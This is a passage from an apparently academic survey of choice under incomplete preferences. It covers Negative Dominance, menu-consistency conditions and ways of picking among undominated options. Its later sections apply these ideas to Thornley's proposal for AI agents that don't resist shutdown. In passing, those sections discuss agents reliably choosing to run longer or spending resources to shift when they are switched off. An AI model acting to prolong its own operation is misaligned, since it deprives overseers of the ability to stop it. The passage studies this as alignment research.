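Independence is the condition that f is at least as good as g if and only if a lottery that gives f with probability α and h otherwise is at least as good as the same lottery with g in place of f.

But in the running example, the unanimity rule violates another principle:

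Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers f to g, then it prefers some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g.

The agent prefers the coin flip between A and B to C, but prefers neither A nor B to C. Opaque sweetening does not violate Negative Dominance, because the agent prefers A to A-minus, even though these prizes occur in different states. Someone can therefore reject the state-by-state rule and still accept Negative Dominance. For complete preferences, Negative Dominance is uncontroversial, because it only rules out preferring f to g when every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f.

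*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proves that Independence and Negative Dominance conflict for an agent with sufficiently rich preference gaps. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* explains the proof using a collector named Mira. She values each extra matchstick as much as the one before, and likewise each extra marble, and she is neutral about risk. But she has no preference between keeping her present collection and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping it and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. We can write changes to her collection as (matchsticks, marbles), so that keeping what she has is (0, 0).

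1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of four marbles.
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between (0, 0) and a four-sided die roll that combines these gambles, with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both changes are improvements, so she prefers the new die roll to (0, 0).
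4. Two of the new outcomes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks. An even chance of each is as good as their average, (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
5. By Independence, the improved die roll is as good as a fair coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). Mira must therefore prefer this coin flip to (0, 0), although she prefers neither of its outcomes to (0, 0).

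The proof works as long as Mira has gaps for some trades that gain her matchsticks and some that gain her marbles. Other trades needn't produce gaps. For example, she would happily give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. Lederman also shows that the conflict remains if she is averse to risk or values each extra marble less as she gets more.

A very large set of utility functions can avoid the conflict, such as the set of all functions that never fall when pay or free time rises. One of these functions assigns 1 to any job that scores at least 4 on both and 0 to all others. It gives C a utility of 1 and the coin flip between A and B a utility of 0, so the agent no longer prefers the coin flip. Lederman proves that Independence and Negative Dominance are compatible with a set like this. But the agent would also have preference gaps when only pay was at stake. It would never prefer a gamble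 on pay to a sure amount unless the gamble's worst prize was at least that amount.

### Which principle to give up

Lederman supports Negative Dominance with a comparison between menus. Suppose Mira may choose any of (0, 0), (4, −2) and (−2, 4). We then replace the two trades with a coin flip between them. It would be strange if she now had to choose the coin flip, since she doesn't care about gambling for its own sake.

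Maximality permits C from the menu of A, B and C but forbids it when the alternative is a coin flip between A and B, which is a problem for the rule. Levi's E-admissibility rejects C in both cases. Lederman notes that this avoids the problem, but finds it implausible that Mira may keep what she has when offered either trade alone and not when offered both.

Francis and Gustafsson give a counterexample to Negative Dominance. A new employee can accept a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or take a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the sure package. Yet she might not prefer the sure package to either of the packages in the gamble. They think Negative Dominance gives too much weight to how whole outcomes compare, when the employee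 cares about money and holiday.

Lederman makes the opposite complaint about Independence, which requires Mira to care about features of the whole gamble, not only which prizes she prefers. He suggests that this would make sense if her gaps reflected indeterminacy about what is best for her, because it might then be determinate that at least one of the trades is better than (0, 0), but indeterminate which one. Someone who thinks that neither trade is better, even indeterminately, can't accept this explanation.

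Lederman also develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. It values a lottery at its average when the agent can compare every pair of its outcomes. A coin flip between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) is as good as (1, 1), but a flip between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is not, although it has the same average. Lederman proves that the theory also satisfies stochastic dominance. Its drawback is that Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and each of the gambles in step 1 of the proof, but not between (0, 0) and the die roll that combines them. Theories of risk aversion usually explain violations of Independence by appealing to the security of a guaranteed result, and Lederman doesn't see how that explanation would work here.

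### An argument against gaps in value

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps altogether. Their argument concerns what is better for people, and better overall, rather than what one agent prefers. Suppose an artist's life, a, is not better than, worse than, or exactly as good as a banker's life, b. A slightly better version of the artist's life, a+, is also incomparable with b. A fair coin determines the lives of two people.

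| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed lives | Ann gets a, Bob gets b | Ann gets b, Bob gets a |
| Same lives | Both get a+ | Both get b |

1. The same-lives lottery gives each person an even chance of a+ or b, which is better than the even chance of a or b in the mixed-lives lottery.
2. They call their next principle Personal Good. If everyone has the same chance of existing under two lotteries, and one gives everybody at least as good chances in life and somebody better chances, that lottery is better overall. So the same-lives lottery is better.
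3. If a and b are incomparable, then two outcomes that differ only in whether one person gets a or b are also incomparable. A small enough improvement doesn't change this. Both outcomes of the same-lives lottery are therefore incomparable with both outcomes of the mixed-lives lottery.
4. By Negative Dominance, the same-lives lottery is not better. This contradicts step 2.

Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to other sources of incomparability. If b stands for not existing, the argument counts against the view that adding a person can make the world neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as it was. If groups replace Ann and Bob, the argument also applies to trade-offs between total welfare and equality.

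A defender of gaps could reject Personal Good. Egalitarians already have a reason to, because the principle implies that a coin flip giving one person slightly more than 1 and the other nothing is better than a coin flip giving both people 1 or both nothing. But that reason doesn't apply to the case of Ann and Bob, where the same-lives lottery guarantees equality. Another reason comes from lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues construct one that gives every possible person better chances than another lottery does, but is certain to produce negative total welfare, while the other is certain to produce positive total welfare. So Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict even without gaps, and at least one of them can't hold universally.

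They think defenders of gaps would more naturally reject Negative Dominance. On this view, overall value only summarises how things go for each person, so comparing whole outcomes can miss a decisive reason to favour a lottery. Lederman doubts that this defence extends to Mira, because marbles and matchsticks, unlike people, have no interests.

A third reply replaces Negative Dominance with the weaker principle that one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of filling the gaps, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The coin flip between A and B passes this test against C, because at every weight either A or B is worth at least 5. Any agent that follows the unanimity rule satisfies the weaker principle, since a lottery can't have a higher average value than another unless one of its outcomes is worth more than one of the other's. But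 such an agent may still prefer one lottery to another when it has no preference between any of their outcomes. Thornley uses Negative Dominance to rule this out when he extends POST to lotteries.

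## How choices change when the menu changes

Under E-admissibility, the agent may take job C when the only other offer is A or the only other offer is B, but not when both are available. Under minimax regret, the agent picks C when all three jobs are available, but picks A if the employer withdraws B. Economists assess patterns like these with consistency conditions, which restrict how choices from one menu can differ from choices from another.

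### Five conditions

Let c(S) be the set of options that a rule permits from menu S. We write T ⊆ S when every option in T is also in S, and S ∪ T for the menu that combines the two. We assume that menus are finite, except in one example below, and that the rule always permits at least one option.

- Contraction consistency, or alpha: removing other options from a menu never rules out an option that the rule permitted. If x is in both T and c(S), and T ⊆ S, then x is in c(T).
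- Expansion consistency, or gamma: if the rule permits an option from each of two menus, it also permits that option from the combined menu. If x is in both c(S) and c(T), then x is in c(S ∪ T).
- Beta: if the rule permits two options from a menu, then from any larger menu it permits both or neither. If x and y are in c(T), and T ⊆ S, then x is in c(S) if and only if y is in c(S).
- The Aizerman condition: removing rejected options from a menu never makes another rejected option permissible. If c(S) ⊆ T ⊆ S, then c(T) ⊆ c(S).
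- Path independence: choosing from each part of a menu, and then from the options that remain, gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. In symbols, c(S ∪ T) = c(c(S) ∪ c(T)).

The Greek letters are Sen's, and the fourth condition is named after the Soviet control theorist Mark Aizerman. *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* credits path independence to the economist Charles Plott, who saw it as a way to weaken the usual standard of rationality.

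Path independence lets an agent with a thousand options shortlist them in batches, in any order, without affecting the result. *Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan 2021) applies it to school admissions. In one common procedure, pupils apply in rounds, and each school provisionally accepts some applicants and rejects the rest. If the schools' choice rules are path independent, these rejections can be final, because a school will never want a rejected pupil back when more applicants arrive.

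### Why alpha and the Aizerman condition give path independence

Suppose a rule satisfies alpha and the Aizerman condition. We take two menus, S and T, and call c(S) ∪ c(T) the shortlist.

1. Any option in c(S ∪ T) comes from S or from T. If it comes from S, then it is in c(S) by alpha, and if it comes from T, it is in c(T). So the shortlist includes everything in c(S ∪ T).
2. The shortlist therefore leaves out only options that the rule rejects from S ∪ T. By the Aizerman condition, the rule permits nothing from the shortlist that it rejects from S ∪ T.
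3. By alpha, everything in c(S ∪ T) is still permissible when the agent chooses from the shortlist.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that c(S ∪ T) and c(c(S) ∪ c(T)) are the same set.

The converse also holds. To derive alpha, we split S into T and the remaining options. By path independence, every option in c(S) is in the choice set of one of these parts, so any of them that belongs to T must be in c(T).

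For the Aizerman condition, suppose T is a subset of S that includes all of c(S). Applying path independence to S and itself gives c(c(S)) = c(S). Since T ∪ c(S) = T, path independence then gives c(T) = c(c(T) ∪ c(S)). Since S ∪ T = S, it also gives c(S) = c(c(S) ∪ c(T)), so c(T) = c(S).

Alva and Doğan prove the same equivalence using the condition that removing rejected options leaves the choice set unchanged. This condition is stronger than the Aizerman condition in general, but the two are equivalent for rules that satisfy alpha.

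### The rules compared

| Rule | Alpha | Gamma | Aizerman | Path independence | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| E-admissibility | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interval dominance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin, maximax, Hurwicz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | No | No | No | No |

Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule satisfy every condition because they rank all options on one scale and pick the top. (This assumes that the scale doesn't itself depend on the menu.)

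Maximality satisfies alpha because removing options can't create a new reason to reject the ones that remain. It satisfies gamma because if nothing in S and nothing in T beats an option, nothing in the combined menu does. For the Aizerman condition, suppose something in S beats x. In a finite menu, some undominated option z then beats x. If T includes everything in c(S), it includes z, so x is not permissible from T either.

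Maximality violates beta. It permits both A-minus and B when they are the only options, but if the employer adds A, it rules out A-minus and still permits B. This is another form of the improvement test for preference gaps. Beta's appeal depends on assuming that two options are equally good whenever the agent may choose either, and that assumption is mistaken for an agent with preference gaps.

Interval dominance works like maximality but with a more demanding test for when one option beats another, so the same arguments apply. It violates beta because it permits both D and A-minus when they are the only options, but adding C makes D impermissible while A-minus stays permissible.

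E-admissibility satisfies alpha because an option that is best under some utility function remains best under it when other options are removed. It also satisfies the Aizerman condition. Suppose x is best in T under a function u, and T includes everything in c(S). The best option in S under u is then also in T, so x is at least as good as that option and is therefore best in S too. But C shows that E-admissibility violates gamma. It also violates beta, because adding A to a menu of B and C removes C, but not B, from the admissible options.

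The results for minimax regret come from calculating each option's largest regret on four menus.

| Menu | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 6 | C |
| A, C | 4 | – | 6 | A |
| B, C | – | 4 | 6 | B |
| A, B | 10 | 10 | – | A or B |

When B is available, A's largest regret is 10, because A scores 0 on free time and B scores 10. Without B, the best free-time score is C's 4, so A's largest regret falls to 4. The rule violates alpha because it permits C from the full menu but not when only A and C are available. It violates the Aizerman condition because removing B, which it rejected, makes A permissible. It violates gamma because it permits A when the only alternative is B and when the only alternative is C, but not when both are available.

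Shortlisting in batches would also go wrong. If the agent first chooses between A and C, it keeps A, so its final choice is between A and B, although it would have picked C from all three. The rule also violates beta. It permits both A and B when they are the only offers. If the employer adds a job that scores −1 on pay and 12 on free time, the largest regrets are 12 for A, 10 for B and 11 for the new job, so the rule permits only B.

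Narrowing down the undominated options can also violate alpha. Nishimura and Ok's rule, which uses a second relation to choose among these options, permits the smallest group of undominated options in which every member beats every undominated option outside the group. Suppose an agent has preference gaps between A, B and C, but in pairwise choices it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The rule permits all three options when all three are available, because no smaller group beats the rest. It permits only A when the menu is just A and B, so B is permissible on the larger menu but not on the smaller one. Nishimura and Ok show that their rule still satisfies the Aizerman condition.

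Maximality can violate the Aizerman condition when the menu is infinite. For example, when the landowner could drain her marsh at any cost above zero, maximality required her to leave it alone. If she can only drain it for 0.5 or leave it alone, maximality permits both, so removing rejected options has made draining the marsh permissible.

### From choices back to preferences

If an observer knows which options an agent treats as permissible on every finite menu, but doesn't know what the agent prefers, the observer can use the conditions to work out what kind of preferences could explain these choices.

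| Conditions satisfied | Explanation of the choices |
|---|---|
| Alpha and gamma | The agent permits all undominated options, and its strict preferences are acyclic |
| Alpha, gamma and Aizerman | The agent permits all undominated options, and its strict preferences are transitive |
| Alpha and beta | The agent permits the top options in one complete ranking |

In each row, the choices satisfy the conditions if and only if the explanation is available. To prove the first result, we say that x beats y if the agent permits only x when choosing between the two. If the agent permits x from a larger menu, then by alpha it permits x against each other option separately, so nothing on the menu beats x. Conversely, if nothing on the menu beats x, the agent permits x against each other option, so by repeated use of gamma it permits x from the whole menu. These strict preferences can't form a cycle,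 because the agent would then permit nothing from a menu of the options in the cycle.

*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) attributes the second result to Aizerman. Suppose x beats y and y beats z. Alpha then rules out y and z on the menu of all three, so the agent permits only x. The Aizerman condition implies that it still permits only x when y is removed, so x beats z.

Choices can violate the Aizerman condition when preferences are acyclic but not transitive. For example, a diner might prefer soup to salad and salad to stew, but have no preference between soup and stew. She may choose only soup when all three are available. If the salad runs out, she may also choose stew, because the only dish she preferred to it is gone.

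Alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of whether someone maximises a complete ranking. Under this axiom, if the agent may choose x from a menu that includes y, and may choose y from another menu that includes x, then it may also choose y from the first menu. The agent with the job offers violates the axiom. It may choose A-minus when B is the only alternative, but when A is added to the menu, it may choose B but may no longer choose A-minus.

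In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) weaken the axiom to allow for preference gaps. Their weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority requires an option y on a menu to be permissible if, for each permissible option x on that menu, the agent may choose y from some menu that includes x. A-minus is no longer a problem, because it is never permissible when A is available. But E-admissibility violates the axiom, because it permits only A and B from the menu of A, B and C, even though it permits C when the only alternative is A and when the only alternative is B.

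Eliaz and Ok prove that if an agent's choices satisfy their axiom, a transitive ranking, possibly with gaps, explains them. The converse needs the further assumption that the observer sees a non-empty choice set for every countable menu. Ribeiro (2016), in *Preordens Regulares e Indiferença Comportamental*, argues that the axiom is therefore too strong as a general test. In the marsh case, for example, leaving the marsh alone is the only undominated option on the full menu, and draining it for 0.5 is permissible when leaving it alone is the only alternative. The axiom therefore requires draining it for 0.5 to be permissible from the full menu, although cheaper drainage beats it.

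Ribeiro replaces the axiom with two weaker ones. Under the first, every option on the menu counts, including the rejected ones, so the cheaper ways to drain the marsh count against paying 0.5. The second requires that if the agent picks only x from x and y, and only y from y and z, it also picks only x from x and z. He proves, without any assumption about countable menus, that these two axioms hold exactly when the agent's choices are the undominated options of some transitive ranking.

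### Telling gaps from indifference

Maximality depends only on strict preferences, so an observer needs further evidence to distinguish a gap from indifference. Eliaz and Ok look for this evidence in the agent's other choices. They call a ranking regular if, for every gap between two options, some third option has a gap with one of them and is strictly better or worse than the other. The gap between A and B meets this condition because A-minus is worse than A but has a gap with B. The other seven gaps among the job offers meet it too.

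Ribeiro shows that requiring regularity doesn't restrict which choices a ranking can explain. If any transitive ranking explains an agent's choices, exactly one regular ranking also does. This is the most complete ranking with the same strict preferences, and it counts two options as indifferent whenever transitivity allows. If A, B and C were the only possible offers, it would count all three as indifferent, because the agent would have no strict preferences to rule this out. Regularity matters only when we also want the ranking to reflect what Ribeiro calls behavioural indifference, meaning that swapping one option for another never affects the agent's choices in any other way.

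An agent's choices can't rule out the rival explanation that the improvement test also leaves open, however many menus the observer sees. This explanation is that the agent might have a complete ranking in which indifference isn't transitive. *Maximal-Element Rationalizability* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura 2002) shows that if a transitive ranking with gaps explains an agent's choices, so does a complete ranking in which only strict preferences are transitive. *Rational Choice on Arbitrary Domains* (Bossert and Suzumura 2005) mentions a well-known case in which such rankings are plausible. A coffee drinker who can't taste very small differences in sugar may be indifferent between each cup and the next in a long series, but prefer the first cup to the last. To choose between the two explanations, an observer needs evidence beyond the choice sets, such as knowledge of how the agent was built.

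### When the observer sees only some menus

An observer rarely sees choices from every menu. Suppose we see an agent pick x over y, y over z and z over x, but never see it choose from all three. A cyclic preference can explain these choices because we haven't observed the menu {x, y, z}, where such a preference would leave no maximal option.

Bossert and colleagues give a test that works for any collection of menus. For each option that the agent rejects from a menu, we look for another option on that menu to blame. The choices fit the rule of picking undominated options if and only if we can assign the blame in a way that satisfies two requirements:

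- If we blame x for the rejection of y, the agent never permits y from any observed menu that includes x.
- If we blame x for the rejection of y, we never blame y for the rejection of x.

An agent that follows maximality rejects an option only if it prefers another option on the menu. Suppose an agent that follows E-admissibility rejects C from the menu of A, B and C. This choice alone is consistent with maximality, since the agent might prefer A or B to C. If we also see it permit C when the only alternative is A, maximality can explain its choices only if it prefers B to C. We can rule that out if we see it permit C when the only alternative is B, so it takes all three menus to show that this agent doesn't follow maximality.

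For the preferences to be transitive, the requirements must also hold along chains. For example, if we say that the agent rejects y because of x, and z because of y, then the agent must never permit z when x is available. No chain of these explanations can lead back to the option it started from.

This test is harder than the usual one for a complete ranking because the observer must find a better option that explains each rejection. If an agent always picks the top of a complete ranking, then choosing x when y is available shows that x is at least as good as y, and the observer only has to check these comparisons for contradictions. Bossert and Suzumura point out that this inference fails under maximality, where the choice shows only that y is not better than x. With 20 rejections and three options that could explain each, there are already more than three billion combinations of explanations.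 Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, find that dropping completeness makes testing computationally hard in general, and that a conclusive test may require infinitely many observations.

Experiments on people have given mixed results. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), three models of stable preferences explain the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well, and models with preference gaps fit 22% of all subjects best. *Identifying choice correspondences* describes an experiment with four paid tasks in which complete and transitive preferences explained 40% of the observed choices. Allowing preference gaps explained no more, but allowing choices to depend on the menu raised the figure to 96%. This experiment is weak evidence against gaps, because detecting a gap requires a third option that beats one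 of the other two but not both, and a set of four tasks may not include one. A model that allows menu dependence can also fit a wider range of choices.

### Several orderings instead of one relation

A list of orderings can explain the choices E-admissibility permits among A, B and C, but no preference relation can, because neither A nor B beats C in a direct comparison. According to the Aizerman–Malishevski theorem, a rule is path independent if and only if there is a finite list of strict orderings such that the rule permits an option exactly when at least one ordering ranks it highest in the menu.

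Two orderings are enough for A, B and C. The first ranks them A, C, B, which is the order of the agent's utilities when pay has a weight of 0.7. The second ranks them B, C, A, which is the order when the weight is 0.3.

| Menu | Top of the first ordering | Top of the second ordering | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A, B |
| A, C | A | C | A, C |
| B, C | C | B | B, C |
| A, B | A | B | A, B |

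C is second in both orderings, behind A in one and B in the other, so removing either A or B puts C at the top of one ordering. Choice based on a preference relation excludes C only if a single option is preferred to it, whereas choice based on the orderings can exclude C when a different option ranks above it in each.

Alva and Doğan illustrate the theorem with the same pattern of choices. Any rule that collects the top options of several orderings is path independent, by the argument already given for E-admissibility. To prove the other direction, we construct the orderings from the choices. The following is a shorter version of their proof:

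1. Start with all the options. Remove one that the rule permits, then one that it permits from those left, and so on until none remain. The order of removal is a ranking, with the first option removed at the top. Collect every ranking that we can produce this way.
2. Suppose one of these rankings puts x top in menu S. Just before we removed x, all of S was still there, and the rule permitted x from the options left. By alpha, it also permits x from S.
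3. Conversely, suppose the rule permits x from S. Start again with all the options, and keep removing permitted options that are not in S until every permitted option is in S. By the Aizerman condition, anything that the rule permits from S is now permissible from the options left, so we can remove x next. This gives a ranking that puts x above everything else in S.

When we apply this to E-admissibility on A, B and C, we get the four rankings that don't put C first. Since two of these are enough to explain the choices, the theorem doesn't tell us which utilities the agent actually has. (The orderings could also belong to different agents who make a decision together.)

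Maximality is path independent on finite menus, so the theorem also applies to it. For the job offers, maximality's list of orderings must include one with C at the top, which is the kind of ranking Levi refuses to count.

### When depending on the menu is reasonable

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that conditions like alpha can't show whether someone's choices are consistent. He calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because we can judge consistency only by considering something outside the choices, such as the person's goals, values or norms.

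Suppose a guest would like some cake but thinks it rude to take the last slice. She takes a slice if there are two, but declines if there is only one. Her choices violate alpha but are not irrational. A menu can also provide information. A diner in an unfamiliar café might choose salad over steak, but switch to steak on seeing that the café also serves lobster, because this suggests that the chef is skilled. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed cases like this in 1957.

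A defender of alpha can reply that these examples describe the options too coarsely. Taking the last slice is a different act from taking one of two, and a steak from a skilled chef is a different meal. On that description, no option appears on both menus, so alpha doesn't apply. But if every option's description includes the whole menu, no choices can violate alpha. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, instead add norms to the standard theory and ask whether a preference explains the choices given those norms. The guest's choices pass this test because she prefers cake to no cake and follows a norm against taking the last slice.

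Neither excuse works for minimax regret in the job example, because the withdrawal of B gives the agent no information about A or C, and no norm forbids either job. The only justification left is that the agent cares how far it falls short of the best available option. If it does, its utilities should reflect this, but the scores for pay and free time leave it out. If it doesn't, the rule responds to something that doesn't matter to the agent. The rule also makes the agent easy to manipulate, since an employer who wants it to take C instead of A can offer B as well, knowing that the agent will turn B down.

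E-admissibility's violation of gamma is easier to defend, because Levi's reason for rejecting C comes from the agent's own utilities. Sen's point applies here too, since whether that reason is good depends on what the set of utilities represents.

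## Picking one option from several undominated ones

Maximality permits A, B and C from the full menu of job offers, but the agent can take only one job. Most ways of picking use information beyond its preferences, such as which job it already has. The way it picks can also hide its preference gaps by making it choose as if it preferred A to B.

### A fixed ordering

The simplest method is for the agent to discard the dominated options and take whichever remaining option comes first on a list, which might be alphabetical or in the order the offers arrived.

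Some lists lead to cyclic choices even when the agent's preferences are transitive. Suppose the list runs A-minus, B, A. Given A-minus and B, the agent takes A-minus, because neither dominates the other and A-minus comes first. Given B and A, it takes B for the same reason. Given A and A-minus, it takes A, because A dominates A-minus.

The agent avoids cycles if the list never puts an option above one that the agent prefers to it. Of the 120 ways to order the five offers, 30 keep A above A-minus and C above D. With any of these lists, the agent takes the highest-listed option on the menu, just as an agent with complete preferences would take its favorite. An observer who applies the improvement test to the agent's choices will find no preference gaps.

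People may also fill their preference gaps by learning what they want. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, model this as a series of rankings, each keeping the earlier comparisons and adding new ones, until the ranking is complete. An arbitrary list produces a complete ranking without any learning, so the agent can't use its extra comparisons to tell which job suits them better.

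### Staying with the status quo

In the 1980s the economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent with preference gaps keeps what it has unless it prefers something else. Someone with a preference gap between jobs A and B would keep whichever they already have. This method, known as inertia, requires the agent to know which option is the status quo. It also leaves open what the agent should do when it prefers several options to the status quo.

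Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, fill in the missing step. Their agent keeps the status quo unless another option is at least as good on every criterion. If there are several such options, it takes the one with the highest total score. If it has no status quo, it takes the option with the highest total on the whole menu. With pay and free time as the criteria, the rule gives these results when all five jobs are available:

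| Current job | Other jobs at least as good on both criteria | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | A or B |
| B | None | B |
| D | C | C |
| A-minus | A | A |

An agent in job D moves to C, although it would have chosen A or B if it had no job. Its preference gaps therefore make it reluctant to switch, but only if it has a status quo. Without one, the totals rank all the options, so the rule works as a completion and needs a common scale.

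In Masatlioglu and Ok's more general model, each status quo comes with a set of options that the agent is willing to consider, and these sets need not reflect any fixed criteria. The version with criteria depends on a stronger axiom. Under this axiom, if the agent would choose y from a menu when x is the status quo, it must choose only y from that menu when y is the status quo.

People often keep what they have. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch that Masatlioglu and Ok describe, about half of the participants picked the first of two goods when they started with neither, but around 90% kept it when they already owned it. Preference gaps probably can't explain all of this. *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias* (Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu, 2016) reports that people favour the status quo more when the menu is larger. If people gave up the status quo whenever they preferred another option,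 adding options could not make them more likely to keep it. Dean and his co-authors suggest that the status quo also affects which options people notice.

Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study the weaker requirement that the agent choose something at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo or the agent's previous choice. If the reference is job D, the agent may move to C or stay with D, even though C dominates D. If it is job B, the agent must keep B, since no other job is at least as good.

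Under this requirement, we cannot detect gaps from choices alone. If some transitive ranking with gaps explains an agent's choices, we can extend it to a complete ranking that keeps all its comparisons. Everything the agent chose is still at least as good as the reference option, so the complete ranking explains the choices equally well.

A machine may not have an obvious status quo, and Thornley raises the lack of a natural default in some menus as a drawback of status quo rules. Designers could specify a default, as Benavoli and colleagues do in their model of shutdown, where the status quo includes a setting for whether the machine shuts down. But the choice matters a great deal, because inertia favours the default, whether that is to keep running or to leave the shutdown button alone.

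### A second criterion

Levi lets an agent choose among its E-admissible options by comparing their worst cases, which he calls their security. This requires a common scale for the utilities, as maximin does.

A and B both have a lowest score of 0, so the agent can't use security to choose between them and needs a further rule when all five jobs are available. When only A and C are available, a cautious agent always takes C, so its choices between the two don't reveal any preference gap.

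But this method isn't a completion, because no single ranking can explain why the agent picks C over A and C over B, yet picks A or B when all three are available. The method also violates alpha, which E-admissibility satisfies on its own, because the agent may choose A from the full menu but not when C is the only alternative. Levi could reply that C's security doesn't count when A and B are both available, because C isn't E-admissible in that case.

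### Choosing at random

An agent can also choose at random, which requires a source of randomness and a probability for each permitted option. In the simplest version the probabilities are equal, so an agent that follows maximality takes A, B or C with probability 1/3 each.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, study agents that choose at random among exactly the undominated options. The probabilities can take any values above zero. They prove that an agent's choices fit this description if and only if they meet two conditions:

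- The options that the agent sometimes chooses from each menu satisfy alpha.
- Suppose the agent sometimes chooses x in a direct choice against each of the options that it ever takes from a menu containing x. Then it sometimes chooses x from that menu.

An agent that chooses at random among E-admissible options violates the second condition, because it sometimes chooses C in a direct choice against A or B but never when A and B are both available. An agent with complete preferences that tries its second favourite one time in ten also violates it. In direct choices it sometimes picks its third favourite over either of the top two, but never when all three are available.

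Random choice preserves the gap between A and B, and the improvement test can detect that gap. The agent chooses at random between A and B, and between A-minus and B, but always takes A over A-minus. Ok and Tserenjigmid use patterns like this to distinguish gaps from indifference.

Eric Danan shows in *Randomization vs. selection* that an agent may lose money over a series of choices if it systematically randomizes between options it can't compare, and that it can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one. Randomizing between options it values equally doesn't cause such a loss.

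Experiments on people support the existence of preference gaps more clearly than they support any account of how people deal with them. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva 2022) notes that the same person often makes different choices from the same options. People might do this because they randomize when they can't compare their options, but Ok and Tserenjigmid list several other possible reasons, including mistakes, changing tastes and curiosity. Abul Naga and Papi summarise more direct evidence of gaps. Qiu and Ong found strong evidence of indecision in an experiment designed to separate it from indifference, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people's choices became less consistent when they had to choose. People who can't compare two options may therefore choose differently on different occasions, but this doesn't show that they randomize on purpose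 or give each option an equal chance.

### Preference as reliable choice

For his shutdown proposal, Thornley defines preference by what an agent does:

- The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when those are the only two options.
- The agent lacks a preference between X and Y if and only if it would choose between them at random.

On this definition, how an agent picks partly determines what it prefers. The table shows what four agents would choose if they all started with the same preference gap between A and B.

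| Way of picking | A or B | A-minus or B | What the choices indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | Always A | Always A-minus | Preference for A over B |
| Keeping B, the current job | Always B | Always B | Preference for B over A |
| Highest worst case, with ties broken at random | Either | Always B | Indifference between A and B |
| Random choice | Either | Either | Gap between A and B |

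A fixed tie-break therefore turns a gap into a preference, and only the last agent still has a gap. With preference defined this way, POST requires an agent to choose randomly between trajectories of different lengths, because an agent that always broke ties in favour of the longer trajectory would count as preferring it.

A natural objection is that this definition doesn't separate how an agent picks from what it values. A shopper who always takes the nearest of several identical tins doesn't value that tin more than the others. Conversely, someone who prefers tea may occasionally order coffee by mistake, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she has no preference.

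Thornley replies that he is using "preference" as a technical term. He thinks behaviour is all that matters when the aim is to build an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, but he doesn't claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only behaviour. This seems right for that purpose. If an agent reliably chooses to run for longer, it makes little difference to the people trying to switch it off whether it values running or follows a list that ranks long trajectories first.

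But choosing at random doesn't by itself make an agent safe. Designers want an agent that won't spend resources to change when it shuts down, and an agent could choose at random between shutting down earlier and shutting down later yet still spend resources to make one of them more likely. To rule this out, Thornley needs a further assumption about how competent agents behave.

The definition also doesn't account for how often the agent chooses each option. Suppose an agent chooses X over Y 99% of the time. By Thornley's definition it lacks a preference, but Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that the agent prefers X and occasionally chooses Y by mistake. They warn that their own tests share this weakness, because the tests depend only on which options an agent ever chooses. An agent that chose each option on every menu at least some of the time would pass, whatever the probabilities.

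### Counting options or counting lengths

Suppose an agent can choose one short trajectory or any of three long ones. It values the long ones equally, perhaps because they are three routes to the same result, and it has a preference gap between each of them and the short one. All four are undominated. The probability that the agent chooses a long trajectory is three-quarters if it picks among the four with equal probability, but one-half if it first picks between short and long with equal probability.

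| Method | Short trajectory | Each long trajectory | Long trajectories in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for each option | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Equal chances for each length, then for each option of that length | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

With 99 long trajectories instead of three, the first method would lead to a long run 99% of the time. The agent still has no preference about length. Long runs are more likely only because there are more long trajectories. Thornley's Maximality condition allows both methods because it doesn't fix the probabilities.

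If the agent picks each undominated job offer with equal probability, withdrawing an offer's best rival can also make the agent less likely to choose that offer. Suppose the menu contains A, B, A-minus and another inferior version of A, which scores 8 on pay and −0.5 on free time. Only A and B are undominated, so the agent takes B with probability 1/2. If the employer withdraws A, nothing dominates the two inferior versions any longer, and the probability of B falls to 1/3.

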